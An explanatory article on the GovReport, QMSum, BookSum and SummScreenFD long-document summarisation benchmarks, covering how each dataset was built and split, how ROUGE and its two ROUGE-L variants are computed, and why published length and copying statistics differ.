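# Long-document summarisation benchmarks: GovReport, QMSum, BookSum and SummScreenFD

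## What a summarisation benchmark measures

GovReport, QMSum, BookSum and SummScreenFD are datasets, all released in 2021, for testing how well a language model summarises long documents. Each pairs documents with summaries written by people. The documents range from about 5,000 words for a television script to more than 110,000 for a whole book, while the news articles used in most earlier work have fewer than 1,000.

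GovReport, introduced in *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2021), contains 19,466 reports by two bodies that do research for the US Congress, each paired with its published summary. QMSum contains transcripts of 232 meetings. A model receives a question with each transcript and must summarise only the relevant parts, a task known as query-based summarisation. BookSum, introduced in *BOOKSUM* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), pairs novels, plays and stories with summaries of their paragraphs, chapters and full texts. SummScreenFD pairs transcripts of episodes from 88 television shows with recaps written by volunteers on Wikipedia and the television site TVMaze.

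### From documents to a score

Each example in a summarisation dataset pairs a source, the document a model has to summarise, with a reference summary written by a person. Developers train a model on the training part of the dataset, choose its settings using the validation part, and report its score on the test part. GovReport has 17,519 training pairs, 974 validation pairs and 973 test pairs.

A model trained on a test summary could reproduce it from memory, so the training and test data need to be separated with some care. Huang and colleagues divided the GovReport reports by publication date. Kryściński and colleagues kept everything from one book in the same part of BookSum, since a model trained on a chapter's summary would have an unfair advantage in summarising the whole book. *SCROLLS* (2022), a suite that combines GovReport, QMSum and SummScreenFD with four other long-text datasets,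 keeps the test set's reference summaries private. Developers submit their model's summaries and the suite's website computes the scores.

Researchers test models on these benchmarks either fine-tuned or zero-shot. A fine-tuned model has first trained on the dataset's training portion. A zero-shot model has seen no examples from the dataset and is given only the source, now usually with a written instruction. Kryściński and colleagues tested several models both ways on book chapters, using ROUGE-1, which scores the words a summary shares with its reference from 0 to 100. BART, a standard summarisation model at the time, scored 31.5 zero-shot and 37.5 after fine-tuning, and T5, another standard model, scored 31.3 and 36.6. Some of this gain may come from learning the references' typical length and phrasing, since matching these raises a score based on shared words. Zero-shot and fine-tuned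 scores on the same dataset are therefore not directly comparable.

### Short news and lead bias

Before the long-document datasets, the usual tests were CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail contains articles from the CNN and Daily Mail websites, with the highlights that accompany each article as its reference summary. Kryściński and colleagues report an average of 804 words per article and 60 per summary. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) uses a version with 287,226 training pairs, 13,368 validation pairs and 11,490 test pairs.

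*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. BBC articles often open with a one-sentence introduction. Narayan and colleagues removed that sentence from the article and used it as the reference summary. The remaining articles are about 430 words long, and the summaries about 24.

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary uses new wording. XSum was designed as a test that a system could not pass by copying. One of its reference summaries reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The article refers to a middle-aged man and a young girl, and mentions a small recreational plane only further down. Across the dataset, 83% of the two-word sequences in the reference summaries do not occur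 in the source, compared with 54% for both CNN and DailyMail.

News reports tend to put the main facts first, a habit that researchers call lead bias. As a result, an article's first three sentences are a very strong baseline summary on CNN/DailyMail. See and colleagues found that this baseline scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, while their own abstractive model, the best of its kind at the time, scored 39.5. On ROUGE-L, one of the other two scores they used, the gap was only 0.2 points, within the margin of error. They attributed the baseline's strength partly to the position of the facts and partly to the many reasonable ways of choosing three or four highlights from an article of 39 sentences, which make it safer to keep the opening's original wording when the score counts shared words.

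Another of their results bears more directly on position. Their model scored significantly higher when given only the first 400 tokens of each article than when given the first 800. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, usually a word or part of a word, and 400 tokens came to about 20 sentences, or half an average article.

Truncation means cutting off whatever part of a source does not fit into a model's context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. It did little harm on news because most articles fitted, and in CNN/DailyMail the end of an over-long article mattered least. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) report in *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* that the pre-trained models of the time were usually limited to 1,024 tokens, while the average article had 774 tokens in CNN/DailyMail and 438 in XSum. The average GovReport source has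 9,400 words, and the same window would hold roughly the first tenth of it.

The first sentence of an XSum article scores only 16.3 on ROUGE-1, but this does not make XSum an exception to lead bias, because the dataset removes each article's original opening sentence and uses it as the reference. The references are also worded differently from the remaining text. Narayan and colleagues tested an oracle, which uses the reference to pick the best single sentence from each article. It scored 29.8, while a similar oracle on DailyMail scored 55.1. The low score for the opening of an XSum article therefore reflects paraphrase more than facts that appear deep in the text.

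### How ROUGE compares two summaries

In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a large US-sponsored test of summarisation systems, would take more than 3,000 hours. Lin instead proposed ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a family of scores that a computer can calculate by counting what a model's summary and the reference have in common.

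An n-gram is a run of *n* neighbouring words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbours. Let *m* be the number of n-grams that the two summaries share, *c* the number in the model's summary and *r* the number in the reference. Then:

- precision P = m / c, the share of the model's summary that also occurs in the reference
- recall R = m / r, the share of the reference that the model's summary recovers
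- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high

A word that occurs twice in one summary and once in the other counts as one match. Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone, so a model can raise its score by writing more. See and colleagues reported F1, which combines recall with precision, and padding lowers precision. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

ROUGE-L uses the same three formulas, but *m* is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here *c* and *r* are the lengths of the two texts in words.

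In an invented example, the eight-word reference is "the agency delayed the bridge repair until spring" and the seven-word model summary is "the agency delayed repair of the bridge". Six words match: "the" twice, "agency", "delayed", "repair" and "bridge". Three pairs of adjacent words match: "the agency", "agency delayed" and "the bridge". The longest common subsequence is "the agency delayed the bridge", which has five words.

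| Score | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 6 | 6/7 | 6/8 | 80.0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 3 | 3/6 | 3/7 | 46.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 5 | 5/7 | 5/8 | 66.7 |

Lin used a shorter example to show why word order deserves its own score. The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with the reference "police killed the gunman", so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L gives the first 75 and the second 50. However, none of the three scores measures factual accuracy. A copy of the bridge sentence with "autumn" in place of "spring" would get 87.5 on ROUGE-1, more than the accurate summary in the table.

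The scores also depend on how the software prepares the text. The scoring program in *SCROLLS* puts everything in lower case and replaces punctuation with spaces. Some programs also strip word endings, so that "repairs" matches "repair". In a GitHub discussion, a user ran two ROUGE packages on the same summaries and got ROUGE-1 scores of 33.5 and 34.8. A one-point difference between two papers may therefore be due entirely to the scoring software.

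### One number from three

Test suites often need a single figure per dataset. *SCROLLS* uses the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which is the cube root of their product. Its highest-scoring model on GovReport was LED (Longformer Encoder-Decoder), a relative of BART for longer inputs, which scored 56.2, 26.6 and 28.8 on the three metrics, respectively. The geometric mean of these scores is 35.0, while the ordinary average would be 37.2.

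A geometric mean depends on proportional changes in the scores. Two more points of ROUGE-2 would raise LED's result by about 0.9, but two more points of ROUGE-1 would raise it by only about 0.4, because two points are a larger fraction of LED's ROUGE-2 score (26.6) than of its ROUGE-1 score (56.2).

### Two scores called ROUGE-L

Huang and colleagues' best model on GovReport, a version of BART that takes 10,240 tokens of input, scored 56.9 on ROUGE-1, 22.6 on ROUGE-2 and 53.8 on ROUGE-L. LED's ROUGE-1 score is within a point of that model's and its ROUGE-2 score is four points higher, but its ROUGE-L score is 25 points lower. The likely reason is that two different calculations are both called ROUGE-L, since worse summaries could hardly explain the gap.

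One version of ROUGE-L treats each summary as one long string of words and finds the longest common subsequence of the two strings. The other works sentence by sentence. It compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the model's summary and marks the reference words that belong to a longest common subsequence with any of them. It then divides the total number of marked words by the length of the reference for recall, or of the model's summary for precision. In Lin's example, a reference sentence has five words. One sentence of the model's summary matches the first and second, and another matches the first, third and fifth, so four of the five words are marked.

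The two calculations treat sentence order differently. Suppose the reference is "Auditors found waste. Congress cut funding." and a model writes the same two sentences in reverse order. The per-sentence calculation matches all six words and gives a score of 100. The whole-text calculation gives 50, because the longest series of words in the same order in both texts is one three-word sentence. *OrderSum* (2025), a paper on ordering the sentences of a summary, draws the same distinction, though its per-sentence version credits only the best-matching sentence, and concludes that only the whole-text score can reflect a change of order. A GovReport summary has some 550 words, so the order can differ in many places, and whole-text values fall far below ROUGE-1 while per-sentence values stay close to it.

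The labels add to the confusion. Google's *ROUGE score*, which describes a software package for computing these scores, uses "sentence-level" for the whole-text calculation because Lin first defined that formula for a pair of single sentences. It uses "summary-level" for the calculation that goes sentence by sentence. In the package itself, the two are named rougeL and rougeLsum, respectively.

| | Whole text | Sentence by sentence |
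|---|---|---|
| Name in Google's package | rougeL | rougeLsum |
| The two swapped sentences | 50 | 100 |
| ROUGE-L on GovReport | 28.8 (LED, in *SCROLLS*) | 53.8 (Huang and colleagues, probably) |
| ROUGE-1 of the same model | 56.2 | 56.9 |

The *SCROLLS* column certainly uses rougeL, because the suite's scoring code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists that metric for GovReport. The evidence for the other column is indirect. Huang and colleagues label their figure only "R-L", but a value so close to ROUGE-1 fits the per-sentence calculation, and HyperAI's *Extractive Text Summarization On Govreport*, a table of published results, lists the 53.8 under "RougeLsum".

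According to Google's description, See and colleagues' scores on CNN/DailyMail use the per-sentence version of ROUGE-L, so a ROUGE-L of 36 on news and one of 29 on government reports are not on the same scale. The choice of version also affects merged scores. With a ROUGE-L of 53.8 instead of 28.8, LED's geometric mean on GovReport would rise from 35 to about 43 for the same summaries.

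## How the four datasets were made

A ROUGE score measures how closely a model's summary matches a person's, so it matters who that person was writing for. Government analysts wrote the reference summaries in GovReport, study-guide publishers wrote those in BookSum, and television fans wrote those in SummScreenFD. They all wrote for their own readers, and researchers later paired the summaries with the sources. QMSum is the only one of the four whose summaries were written for the dataset itself, by people following detailed instructions.

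### GovReport

For GovReport, Huang and colleagues collected 12,228 reports from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and 7,238 from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which studies policy questions for members of Congress. Each report is paired with the summary its agency published.

GAO gives priority to work that a law requires or that congressional leaders and senior committee members request. Its summaries are for people who need the main results of a report and may read nothing else. In a guide for its staff, GAO (1986) explained why executive summaries suit busy readers and divided them into parts such as background, results in brief and recommendations. The GAO summaries in GovReport follow a later format, Highlights, which has up to three parts in a fixed order. The example in the table summarises a report on data that federal agencies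 share with the states.

| Part of the summary | GAO summaries that contain it | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Why GAO did this study | 94.8% | Federal agencies set cybersecurity rules for states that use their data, and GAO had a request to evaluate those rules |
| What GAO found | All but three | The rules of four agencies often conflict, for instance on how many failed log-ons should lock an account. The share of requirements with such conflicts ranges from 49% to 79% |
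| What GAO recommends | 29.0% | Twelve recommendations to the four agencies and the White House budget office, and how the agencies responded |

To do well on such references, a model has to reproduce agency names, exact percentages and the number of recommendations. Learning the format also helps. Fewer than a third of GAO summaries contain recommendations, so a model that always ended with them would often add words that the reference lacks. A fine-tuned model can learn when to include them, which gives it an advantage over a zero-shot one. Huang and colleagues describe the three-part layout only for GAO, whose reports make up 63% of the dataset.

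Most of the work of building GovReport went into extracting clean text. GAO publishes reports and Highlights as PDFs, but most Highlights also appear on a web page, where extraction is less error-prone. Huang and colleagues kept only the reports whose Highlights they could take from the web. They still had to extract the reports from PDFs, using hand-written rules to find sections and paragraphs.

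The rules relied on a report having a cover page, so reports without one were left out. Huang and colleagues also removed any report in which the rules had left a section empty, found only one section or produced a section title without capital letters, since these were common signs of a failed extraction. Because a failed extraction could also leave a text too short, they discarded the shortest 10% of the remaining reports. Some of these were probably short reports that had been extracted correctly, and removing them would make the GAO part of the dataset slightly longer on average than the agency's actual output.

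The CRS reports needed less processing because the website EveryCRSReport had already converted them from PDF to web pages. Huang and colleagues kept the reports that had expert-written summaries. The collection ends on 20 May 2020 for CRS and 7 July 2020 for GAO. They split each agency's reports by date separately, so that both agencies appear in the training, validation and test data. They also inspected 200 reports by hand to check the quality of the extracted text.

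The version of GovReport in *SCROLLS* has 19,402 report-summary pairs, 64 fewer than the original. It leaves out reports that are less than twice as long as their summary or more than 1,000 times as long. It also leaves out any report that contains its own summary word for word, because a model could get a perfect score by finding and copying the passage.

GovReport has the simplest legal position of the four datasets. According to FDLP, the programme that distributes government publications to libraries, US copyright does not cover work that federal employees produce as part of their duties. GAO therefore lets anyone in the United States copy its reports in full without permission. However, a report may contain photographs or other material that belongs to someone else, and the US rule does not affect copyright protection in other countries.

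### QMSum

*QMSum* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2021) takes its meetings from three sources. The 137 product meetings come from AMI, an existing collection in which teams design a new remote control over the course of a day. Another 59 are weekly meetings of research groups at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley. The remaining 36 are public committee meetings, 25 from the Welsh Parliament and 11 from the Parliament of Canada.

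The product and academic meetings already had summaries, one for each whole meeting. Zhong and colleagues doubted that one paragraph about a long meeting could serve every reader, since one may want to know what the group decided and another what a particular colleague thought. They therefore had annotators write questions about each meeting, called queries, and a separate summary to answer each one. QMSum contains 1,808 of these query-summary pairs.

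The annotators first named three to eight main topics in each meeting and marked every passage in which the participants discussed them. A topic could come up several times. In the guide to their data files, Zhong and colleagues give the example of a Canadian committee meeting on the COVID-19 pandemic, where financial help for vulnerable Canadians comes up in turns 21 to 57, 113 to 119 and 191 to 217. A turn is what one speaker says before another takes over. Small talk also counted as a topic if it took up much of the meeting.

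The annotators then wrote one or two general queries about each meeting as a whole. For the specific queries, they chose two to four of the main topics and wrote about three queries on each. To avoid extremely hard questions, they worked from a list of five general and thirteen specific patterns, such as why the group made a decision or why one speaker disagreed with another. Two patterns were compulsory, a request to summarise the whole meeting and a request to summarise the discussion of a topic. Each query also had to make sense on its own, so an annotator who wrote "How did they reach agreement afterwards?" would have to say what the agreement was about.

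Zhong and colleagues wanted the task to remain summarisation rather than become question answering, where a model can often find the answer in a sentence or two. They therefore required the text relevant to a query to exceed 10 turns or 200 words, which means a single long speech can qualify. In one of their published examples, the query is why the marketing expert disagreed with the industrial designer, and the annotator marked only turn 358 as relevant. That turn would need more than 200 words to meet the requirement.

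In the last stage, the annotators wrote the summaries, using 50 to 150 words for a general query and 20 to 100 for a specific one. Above all, a summary had to agree with the transcript. Annotators also had to use the past tense, write "Project Manager" instead of "PM", and avoid "he" or "she" when a speaker's gender was unclear. If a query asked for someone's opinion, the summary had to include the relevant context as well as the opinion.

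One query about a product meeting is "What did the group discuss about prioritizing remote control features?" The relevant passage runs from turn 343 to turn 390. According to the reference summary, the two designers wanted cutting-edge features, while the marketing expert pointed out that most people would buy the device for ordinary tasks such as changing channels and adjusting the volume. A model has to find these 48 turns among about 400, identify each person's position and condense the discussion into a short paragraph.

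Zhong and colleagues considered the work too complex for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they recruited twelve undergraduates. Two were native English speakers, and ten were non-native speakers studying English literature. Each annotated one meeting as a trial and could continue only after experts had approved the result. The experts also reviewed the annotations at every stage.

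QMSum's annotators followed instructions, so its references are more consistent than a collection from the web would have been. However, none of the annotators had missed a meeting and needed to catch up. They based their queries on a researcher's list of likely interests. A model scores well by writing a short account in the past tense that attributes each view to a speaker, as the instructions asked.

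Zhong and colleagues randomly assigned about 15% of the meetings to validation and another 15% to testing. This produced 1,257 training pairs, 272 validation pairs and 279 test pairs. All queries about one meeting are therefore in the same split, but the meetings are not always independent. A team in the AMI collection met several times in a day, so a random draw could put its first meeting in the training data and a later one in the test data. More than half of the test pairs, 151 of 279, concern the design of a remote control. Committee meetings contribute more pairs than their number suggests because they average 12.6 queries each, compared with 7.2 for product meetings and 6.3 for academic ones.

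The transcripts were available for research before QMSum. The ICSI meetings and their annotations are licensed under Creative Commons CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse them with credit. Zhong and colleagues chose parliamentary committees partly because their records are public.

### BookSum

The novels, plays and short stories in BookSum come from the US edition of Project Gutenberg, a free online library of out-of-copyright books. Kryściński and colleagues took the summaries from archived copies of online study guides, including SparkNotes, CliffsNotes and Shmoop. These summaries retell the plot and explain how the characters are related. They removed passages of analysis not directly related to the content. A model's score therefore depends much more on how well it recounts events than on what it says about a book's style or themes.

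Several guides often cover the same book. Kryściński and colleagues found that summaries of the same text generally agreed in content but had few words in common. As an example, they show the openings of six summaries of the first chapter of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. All six concern the Dashwood family and the inheritance of its estate, Norland Park. The one from CliffsNotes begins with Henry Dashwood's family caring for his elderly uncle, who owns the estate, while Shmoop's begins with the uncle's death and the division of his property. Another begins with Henry's disappointment that his son and grandson are to inherit.

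BookSum treats each study guide's summary of a text as a separate example. It has 12,630 chapter examples from 6,327 chapters and 405 book examples from 217 titles, or about two references per text. A model's summary of a chapter is compared separately with each guide's version, and it cannot match all of them closely because the guides differ in wording.

Because the books and the summaries came from different places, Kryściński and colleagues had to match them at three levels. They paired whole books with summaries by title, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation, and checked the authors' names. To pair chapters, they first divided the books with a program that looks for chapter headings, then finished by hand the many books it had left partly or wholly undivided. They matched the chapters with the study guides by title and number, and inspected every pairing of a book or chapter with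 its summary.

Paragraphs were harder to match with summaries, since study guides do not summarise them one by one. Kryściński and colleagues split each chapter summary into sentences and looked for the paragraph that each sentence described. They tried six ways of measuring how similar a sentence is to a paragraph on 100 sentence-paragraph pairs, and three people judged each resulting match as related, somewhat related or unrelated. The best method uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then compares the two lists. A majority of the judges considered its match at least somewhat related in 78 cases, compared with 66 for an average of ROUGE scores.

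Stable matching turned these similarities into final pairs, so that no sentence and paragraph were both more similar to each other than to their assigned partners. For example, a sentence with a similarity of 0.7 to paragraph A and 0.5 to paragraph B would be paired with B only if A already had a partner with a similarity above 0.7. This produced 146,532 paragraph examples, and Kryściński and colleagues inspected a random sample of them.

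Even the best method failed in 22 of the 100 trial cases, so many of the paragraph references probably do not fit their source. For example, the first paragraph of *Sense and Sensibility* describes how the old owner of Norland Park lost his sister, invited his nephew Henry's family to live with him and spent his last years in comfort. In its reference, from Shmoop, the old man dies and leaves his estate to his relatives, then Henry dies too and his money passes to his wife and children. Henry's death is not in the paragraph. An accurate summary of the paragraph would get a low ROUGE score, and a model trained on many such pairs could learn to add events that its source does not mention.

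Kryściński and colleagues divided BookSum by title, with about 80% of the data for training and 10% each for validation and testing. They put titles that also appear in an earlier dataset of novel chapters in the same split as in that dataset, so that a model trained on one dataset would not be tested on the same books in the other. A tenth of the 217 titles is only about 22, so test results for whole books depend on a small number of works.

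The books and their summaries differ in copyright status. The books are in the public domain in the United States, although Project Gutenberg's *Permissions, Licensing and other Common Requests* confirms their status only there. The study guides are much more recent. Kryściński and colleagues considered their use of copyrighted material legal under fair use, a US rule that permits some uses without the owner's consent. They stress that legality depends on the purpose and the country, and advise others to consult a lawyer. They also say that they used the data only to train models and kept none of it after the research.

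Kryściński and colleagues released scripts for collecting and preparing the BookSum data, though copies of the finished dataset circulate on Hugging Face. In the accompanying legal note, they allow the scripts to be used only for research and leave users responsible for obtaining any rights they need. The same page places the code under the BSD-3 licence, which normally permits commercial use, so the terms are not entirely consistent. A licence for the code also does not settle who owns the summaries.

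### SummScreenFD

SummScreenFD is one half of the SummScreen dataset, and FD stands for ForeverDreaming, the website its transcripts come from. In *SummScreen*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2021) collected transcripts of television episodes from ForeverDreaming and a second website, TV MegaSite. Users of both sites contribute the transcripts, which contain the dialogue with the speakers' names and often short descriptions of scenes and actions. ForeverDreaming has no summaries of its own, so Chen and colleagues took recaps, short retellings of an episode's plot, from Wikipedia and TVMaze.

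A recap tells readers what happened in an episode, so its writer can leave out jokes and conversations that only develop a character. The average ForeverDreaming recap names about 6 characters, while the average transcript has about 21. To produce a similar recap, a model has to identify the important storylines and the characters who drive them. The model is given only the transcript, which Chen and colleagues point out may omit details that viewers could see or hear. A recap writer who has seen the episode may include those details.

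Chen and colleagues used two filters to remove unsuitable pairs:

- **Character overlap.** More than 85% of the characters had to match between the recap and the transcript, as a check that both belonged to the same episode. Since a transcript usually has far more characters, this presumably means the share of the recap's characters that also occur in the transcript. For a recap with six names, even one missing name would reduce the share to 83%, so all six would have to occur.
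- **Character utterances.** The transcript had to contain more than 100 lines with a named speaker. This removed texts that were really subtitles, which give the words but do not identify who speaks them. A line counted if it had a colon among its first eight tokens and a character's name before the colon.

After filtering, the ForeverDreaming part has 4,348 episodes of 88 shows, and the TV MegaSite part has 22,503 episodes of only 10 shows, all soap operas. Chen and colleagues treated the two as separate datasets because they differ in genre, recap length and how much the transcripts describe besides dialogue. *SCROLLS* includes only the ForeverDreaming part, SummScreenFD, because its shows are more diverse, and this choice made it the usual version for testing models on long texts. However, one of the 88 shows supplies 568 episodes, or 13% of the total, while at least half have nine or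 fewer.

The training set has 3,673 episodes, the validation set 338 and the test set 337. Chen and colleagues removed recaps of fewer than 30 tokens from the validation and test sets only. SummScreenFD divides a show's episodes among the three sets, whereas BookSum keeps each title in one set. The training set covers 66 shows and the test set 81, so at least 59 of the 88 shows appear in both. For those shows, a fine-tuned model can learn the main characters and the usual course of an episode from the training episodes. A good score therefore does not show that the model could summarise an unfamiliar show equally well.

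Both transcript websites allowed Chen and colleagues to use and redistribute their material for research. The dataset is available in tokenised and untokenised versions. The untokenised version still includes the episodes that the filters removed, and Chen and colleagues tell users to match its file names with those of the tokenised version to recover the official split.

Television characters rarely explain the plot to each other, whereas government reports usually state their findings outright. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (Chen, 2022), a doctoral thesis on building datasets from sources such as fan websites, names this lack of explanation as one of the main difficulties of the task. For example, according to the recap of an episode of the comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, two friends, Sheldon and Leonard, are enjoying a board game, but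 Amy and Penny then complain that they are tired of going along with the men's wishes.

The transcript opens with Sheldon and Leonard discussing which colour each would like to be, without mentioning a game. Sheldon later proposes that everyone stay in and play "Lord of the Rings Risk", and it becomes clear that this is a board game only when Penny objects that she does not want to spend the day on one. Amy reminds Sheldon that they had agreed to play in the evening, rather than refusing openly. Leonard admits that he never thought Penny would want to join in, and claims to have told Sheldon so, but concedes that he did not say it out loud. The scene contains no direct statement that Leonard is enjoying himself or that the women are fed up, so a summary that copied its lines would miss the conflict that the recap describes.

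The clues can also be far apart. *SCROLLS* includes another episode of the same show, in which Sheldon falls ill and his friends hide from him at a film marathon, leaving Penny to look after him. Early on, Leonard says they need somewhere to hide, and Howard suggests the films. The transcript doesn't confirm that they left Penny with Sheldon on purpose until more than 1,400 words later, when she accuses Leonard of it and he replies that he had to. The recap covers all of this in one sentence.

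## Length, spread and wording of the texts

The passage between Leonard's plan to hide and Penny's accusation is about 600 words longer than an average CNN/DailyMail article. One episode cannot show whether such distances are common, so researchers have used programs to measure whole datasets. The programs count words, look for wording that a summary shares with its source, and record where in the source it occurs.

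### How long the texts are

The source and summary lengths in the table for the four datasets come from the papers that introduced them. Kryściński and colleagues counted the words in CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Huang and colleagues counted those in arXiv and PubMed, two collections of scientific papers whose abstracts serve as reference summaries. *SCROLLS* reports its own word counts for the three datasets it includes. *Unlimiformer* (Bertsch, Alon and colleagues, 2023) and *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (Saxena, Tang and Keller, 2025), which both present methods for very long inputs, report lengths in tokens instead. All figures are averages.

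| Dataset | Source | Summary | Source in *SCROLLS* (words) | Source in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 9,409 | 553 | 7,886 | 9,616 |
| QMSum | 9,070 | 70 | 9,497 | 13,325 |
| SummScreenFD | 7,605 | 114 | 5,598 | 8,417 or 8,987 |
| BookSum, paragraphs | 160 | 41 | – | – |
| BookSum, chapters | 5,102 | 505 | – | – |
| BookSum, books | 112,885 | 1,167 | – | 139,219 or 143,301 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 804 | 60 | – | – |
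| XSum | 438 | 24 | – | – |
| arXiv | 6,030 | 273 | – | – |
| PubMed | 3,049 | 202 | – | – |

A BookSum book is about twelve times as long as a GovReport report, but a BookSum paragraph is shorter than a news article, so a BookSum result is hard to interpret unless it specifies which level of text was summarised. The summaries vary almost as much in length. The average GovReport summary is longer than an XSum article, while a QMSum summary is about as long as the highlights of a CNN/DailyMail article.

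Input lengths also vary widely around the averages. Bertsch and colleagues found inputs of 74 to 303,192 tokens in GovReport, 2,365 to 22,635 in SummScreenFD and 8,388 to 642,376 among BookSum's books. A model that can fit only a report of average length would have to truncate many others.

### Why published lengths differ

The dataset papers report longer sources for GovReport than for QMSum, while *SCROLLS* reports the reverse. Both are correct, because the figures depend on what counts as a word, which examples are included and how the average is taken.

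SummScreenFD shows most clearly that the counting method affects the reported length. Chen and colleagues report an average length of 7,605 for 4,348 episodes, while *SCROLLS* reports 5,598 for the same number of episodes. In the extracts that Chen and colleagues print, punctuation marks and parts of contractions are separate units. Under that rule, the line "Penny: I don't know." has seven units, because the colon, the full stop and the "n't" each count. A program that splits text only at spaces would find four. Television scripts have a colon after almost every speaker's name, so the choice of counting method has a large effect.

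The same difference probably explains why GovReport averages 9,409 words in one paper and 7,886 in the other. *SCROLLS* removed 64 reports, but this would explain the gap only if they averaged about 470,000 words each. The 9,616 tokens refer to the *SCROLLS* version of the dataset, so the corresponding word count is 7,886, and the similarity to 9,409 is a coincidence. This gives about 1.2 tokens per word, because a model's tokeniser splits less common words into pieces.

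*On The Adaptation of Unlimiformer for Decoder-Only Transformers* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 tokeniser and found a higher average of 11,395 tokens, but it measured only 611 GAO reports. GAO reports have more sections on average than CRS reports (6.9 against 4.6) and may well be longer, so the increase could come from the tokeniser, the choice of reports or both.

Zhong and colleagues give QMSum's mean meeting length as 9,070 words, while *SCROLLS* gives 9,497, probably because the two papers average differently. The first figure counts each of the 232 meetings once, with means of 6,008 words for product meetings, 13,317 for academic ones and 13,762 for committees. *SCROLLS* treats every query as a separate example. Because committee meetings are long and have the most queries, counting a meeting once for every query about it raises the mean to about 9,440, which is within 1% of the *SCROLLS*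 figure. The average summary lengths in the two papers are almost identical, at 69.6 and 69.7 words, which suggests that both count words the same way here.

It is less clear which examples QMSum's average of 13,325 tokens covers. If it covers the whole dataset, each word takes 1.4 tokens, perhaps because transcribed speech is full of hesitations and broken-off words. The average could also be for the test set alone. In *ZeroSCROLLS*, a version of the suite for zero-shot testing, Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues (2023) report an average of 10,839 words for QMSum's test examples, so the ratio would then be 1.2, as in GovReport.

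QMSum's test set has only about 35 meetings, so a few unusually long ones are enough to raise its average length. The mix of meeting types does not explain the greater length, because weighting the average lengths of the three types by their numbers of test queries gives only about 9,480 words.

### Compression and copied wording

Length alone does not show how much a summary writer had to leave out or rephrase. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a dataset of 1.3 million news articles, defined three measures that later papers adopted. Two of them depend on finding copied runs of words. A program starts at the first word of the summary and looks for the longest run from that point that also occurs in the source. It marks the run as copied, even if it is a single word, and continues after it. A word with no match counts as new. The measures are then:

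- compression ratio = words in the source / words in the summary
- coverage = total length of the copied runs / words in the summary
- density = sum of the squared lengths of the copied runs / words in the summary

Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary that copies one run of three words and another of four. Its coverage is 7/10, or 0.7, and its density is (9 + 16)/10, or 2.5. If the same seven words were copied one at a time, coverage would still be 0.7 but density would drop to 0.7, so density distinguishes copied phrases from shared vocabulary.

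Novelty, a further measure, is the share of a summary's n-grams that do not occur anywhere in the source.

The table's BookSum figures come from Kryściński and colleagues, and most of the others come from Koh and colleagues. Both groups measured CNN/DailyMail and XSum and got similar values, so their figures are roughly comparable. For QMSum and SummScreenFD, the compression ratio is the average source length divided by the average summary length.

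| Dataset | Compression ratio | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 18.7 | 0.94 | 7.7 |
| QMSum | about 130 | – | – |
| SummScreenFD | about 67 | – | – |
| BookSum, paragraphs | 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| BookSum, chapters | 16.0 | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| BookSum, books | 126.2 | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 14.8 | 0.89 | 3.6 |
| XSum | 19.7 | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| arXiv | 41.2 | 0.92 | 3.7 |
| PubMed | 16.6 | 0.89 | 5.6 |

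Dividing one average by another tends to give a lower result than averaging each document's own ratio. For BookSum's books, it would give 97 instead of 126. The QMSum and SummScreenFD figures were calculated this way, so they are probably too low compared with the others. QMSum's ratio also overstates how much a writer has to condense, since most queries concern only part of a meeting.

GovReport's reference summaries copy the most. Dividing density by coverage gives roughly the length of the run that a copied word belongs to, which is eight words in GovReport, four in CNN/DailyMail and two in BookSum's books. *LexSumm and LexT5* (2024), which compares datasets for summarising legal texts, also places GovReport among the most extractive. But density squares the length of each copied run, so long runs count heavily. One copied passage of 100 words would add 18 to the density of a 553-word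 summary, so a minority of summaries with pasted passages could account for much of GovReport's high average.

Coverage is a poor guide to copying when the source is very long. A novel of 113,000 words, for example, contains most of the ordinary words anyone would use to summarise it. BookSum's books have the same coverage as CNN/DailyMail but only half the density. The low coverage of BookSum's paragraphs, 0.50, may partly reflect their imperfect matching with summary sentences, as Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge.

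Koh and colleagues found that copying decreases as compression increases in long-document datasets, and they suggest that writers with little space have to paraphrase to fit everything in. BookSum's chapters indicate that this cannot be the only reason, because their compression ratio is close to GovReport's but their density is less than a quarter as high. A government analyst can reuse a report's own statement of its findings, whereas a study-guide writer has to turn scenes and dialogue into a plot summary.

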